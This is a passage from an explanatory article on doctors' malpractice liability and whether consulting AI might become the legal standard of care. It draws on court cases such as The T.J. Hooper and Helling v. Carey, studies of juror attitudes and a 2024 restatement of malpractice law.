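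Legal scholars had reached much the same conclusion before chatbots arrived. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already planned to do, which wastes much of its value. Glenn Cohen later criticised Kennedy's speech. In *Calibrating AI Reliance* (2025), Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers warned that doctors face an almost superhuman expectation to know when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. In the AMA's survey, doctors named clear rules on liability among their top priorities for regulation.

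Jurors may be more lenient than Anderson fears. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer presented four versions of a case to 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not help the doctor in the same way. But a case may never reach jurors if the judge thinks the expert evidence supports only one side, and insurers settle many of the rest.

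The legal risk of following AI therefore depends on what it suggests. A reminder to order a blood test that any expert would approve of carries little risk. Most of the risk comes from following advice to do something other doctors wouldn't. The checking that Kennedy recommended could consist mainly of reminders, which doctors can act on without waiting for the law to change.

### How the standard could move

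The standard of care usually changes when doctors change what they do. In 1986 Harvard's teaching hospitals and then the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards for monitoring patients during anaesthesia. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure the oxygen in the blood, spread quickly without a court order, and some insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who used them. Within several years it would have been hard to find an expert willing to defend an anaesthetist who worked without one.

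Courts can also require more of a profession than its customary practice. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Broadcasts had warned of the weather, but the tugs had no working radio receivers, and most tug companies didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. An entire industry, he wrote, "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." Applying that reasoning to AI is the best legal argument for Millon's side.

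The Washington Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling was 32 when her eye doctors found that she had glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, often through high pressure in the eye. By then she had been seeing them for years and had lost much of her sight. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession didn't routinely test eye pressure in patients under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court quoted Hand and ruled that the doctors were still negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

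Few courts have followed it. Washington's legislature passed a law the next year to restore the professional standard, although the state's courts later read that law narrowly. Elsewhere, judges have mostly been reluctant to tell doctors how to practise. A judge needs more knowledge to predict how routine testing will affect thousands of healthy people, including those who get unnecessary treatment after a false alarm, than to see that a radio would help a tug.

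A duty to consult AI would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Americans make roughly a billion visits to doctors' offices a year. If checking AI took one minute per visit, it would use up the working time of more than 8,000 full-time doctors. That could still be worthwhile, but nobody knows how many mistakes the checks would prevent or how many unnecessary tests they would lead to. If they prevented one serious mistake in every thousand visits, doctors would spend less than 17 hours checking AI for each mistake prevented. But if the checks also sent 50 of those thousand patients for scans or biopsies they didn't need, they would be much harder to justify.

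A court would also have to decide what counts as consulting AI. An eye-pressure test is a single procedure that produces a number, but "checking AI" could mean using a hospital system that has processed the patient's whole chart or typing two lines into a free chatbot. A doctor who pasted a patient's record into a consumer account might break federal privacy law.

The law has nonetheless become a little more open to Helling's argument. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law influence courts, approved a new restatement of malpractice law. Aaron and colleagues explained in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) that the restatement relies less strictly on what doctors customarily do and gives more weight to evidence about what they should do. It binds only courts that adopt it. In those courts, a patient could argue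 that good trials had made it unreasonable to ignore a particular AI tool, even if most doctors still ignored it. Those trials would have to be done first, and Defend Public Health argues that current models are not technically or legally ready to be the professional standard.

"Eventually, AI will become the standard of care," Anderson said on the podcast, though he expected this to happen "piecemeal," at different times in different places and health systems. A hospital that has built AI into its stroke scans might reach that point years before a rural clinic with two doctors. Eric Hargan, a lawyer who was acting health secretary during Trump's first term, similarly warned in June 2026 that expectations may shift towards consulting AI.

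Under either forecast, doctors are not at risk for what they did before the shift, because courts judge them by the standard of care at the time of treatment. A jury hearing the case in 2030 should still ask what a competent doctor would have done on the day of the visit.
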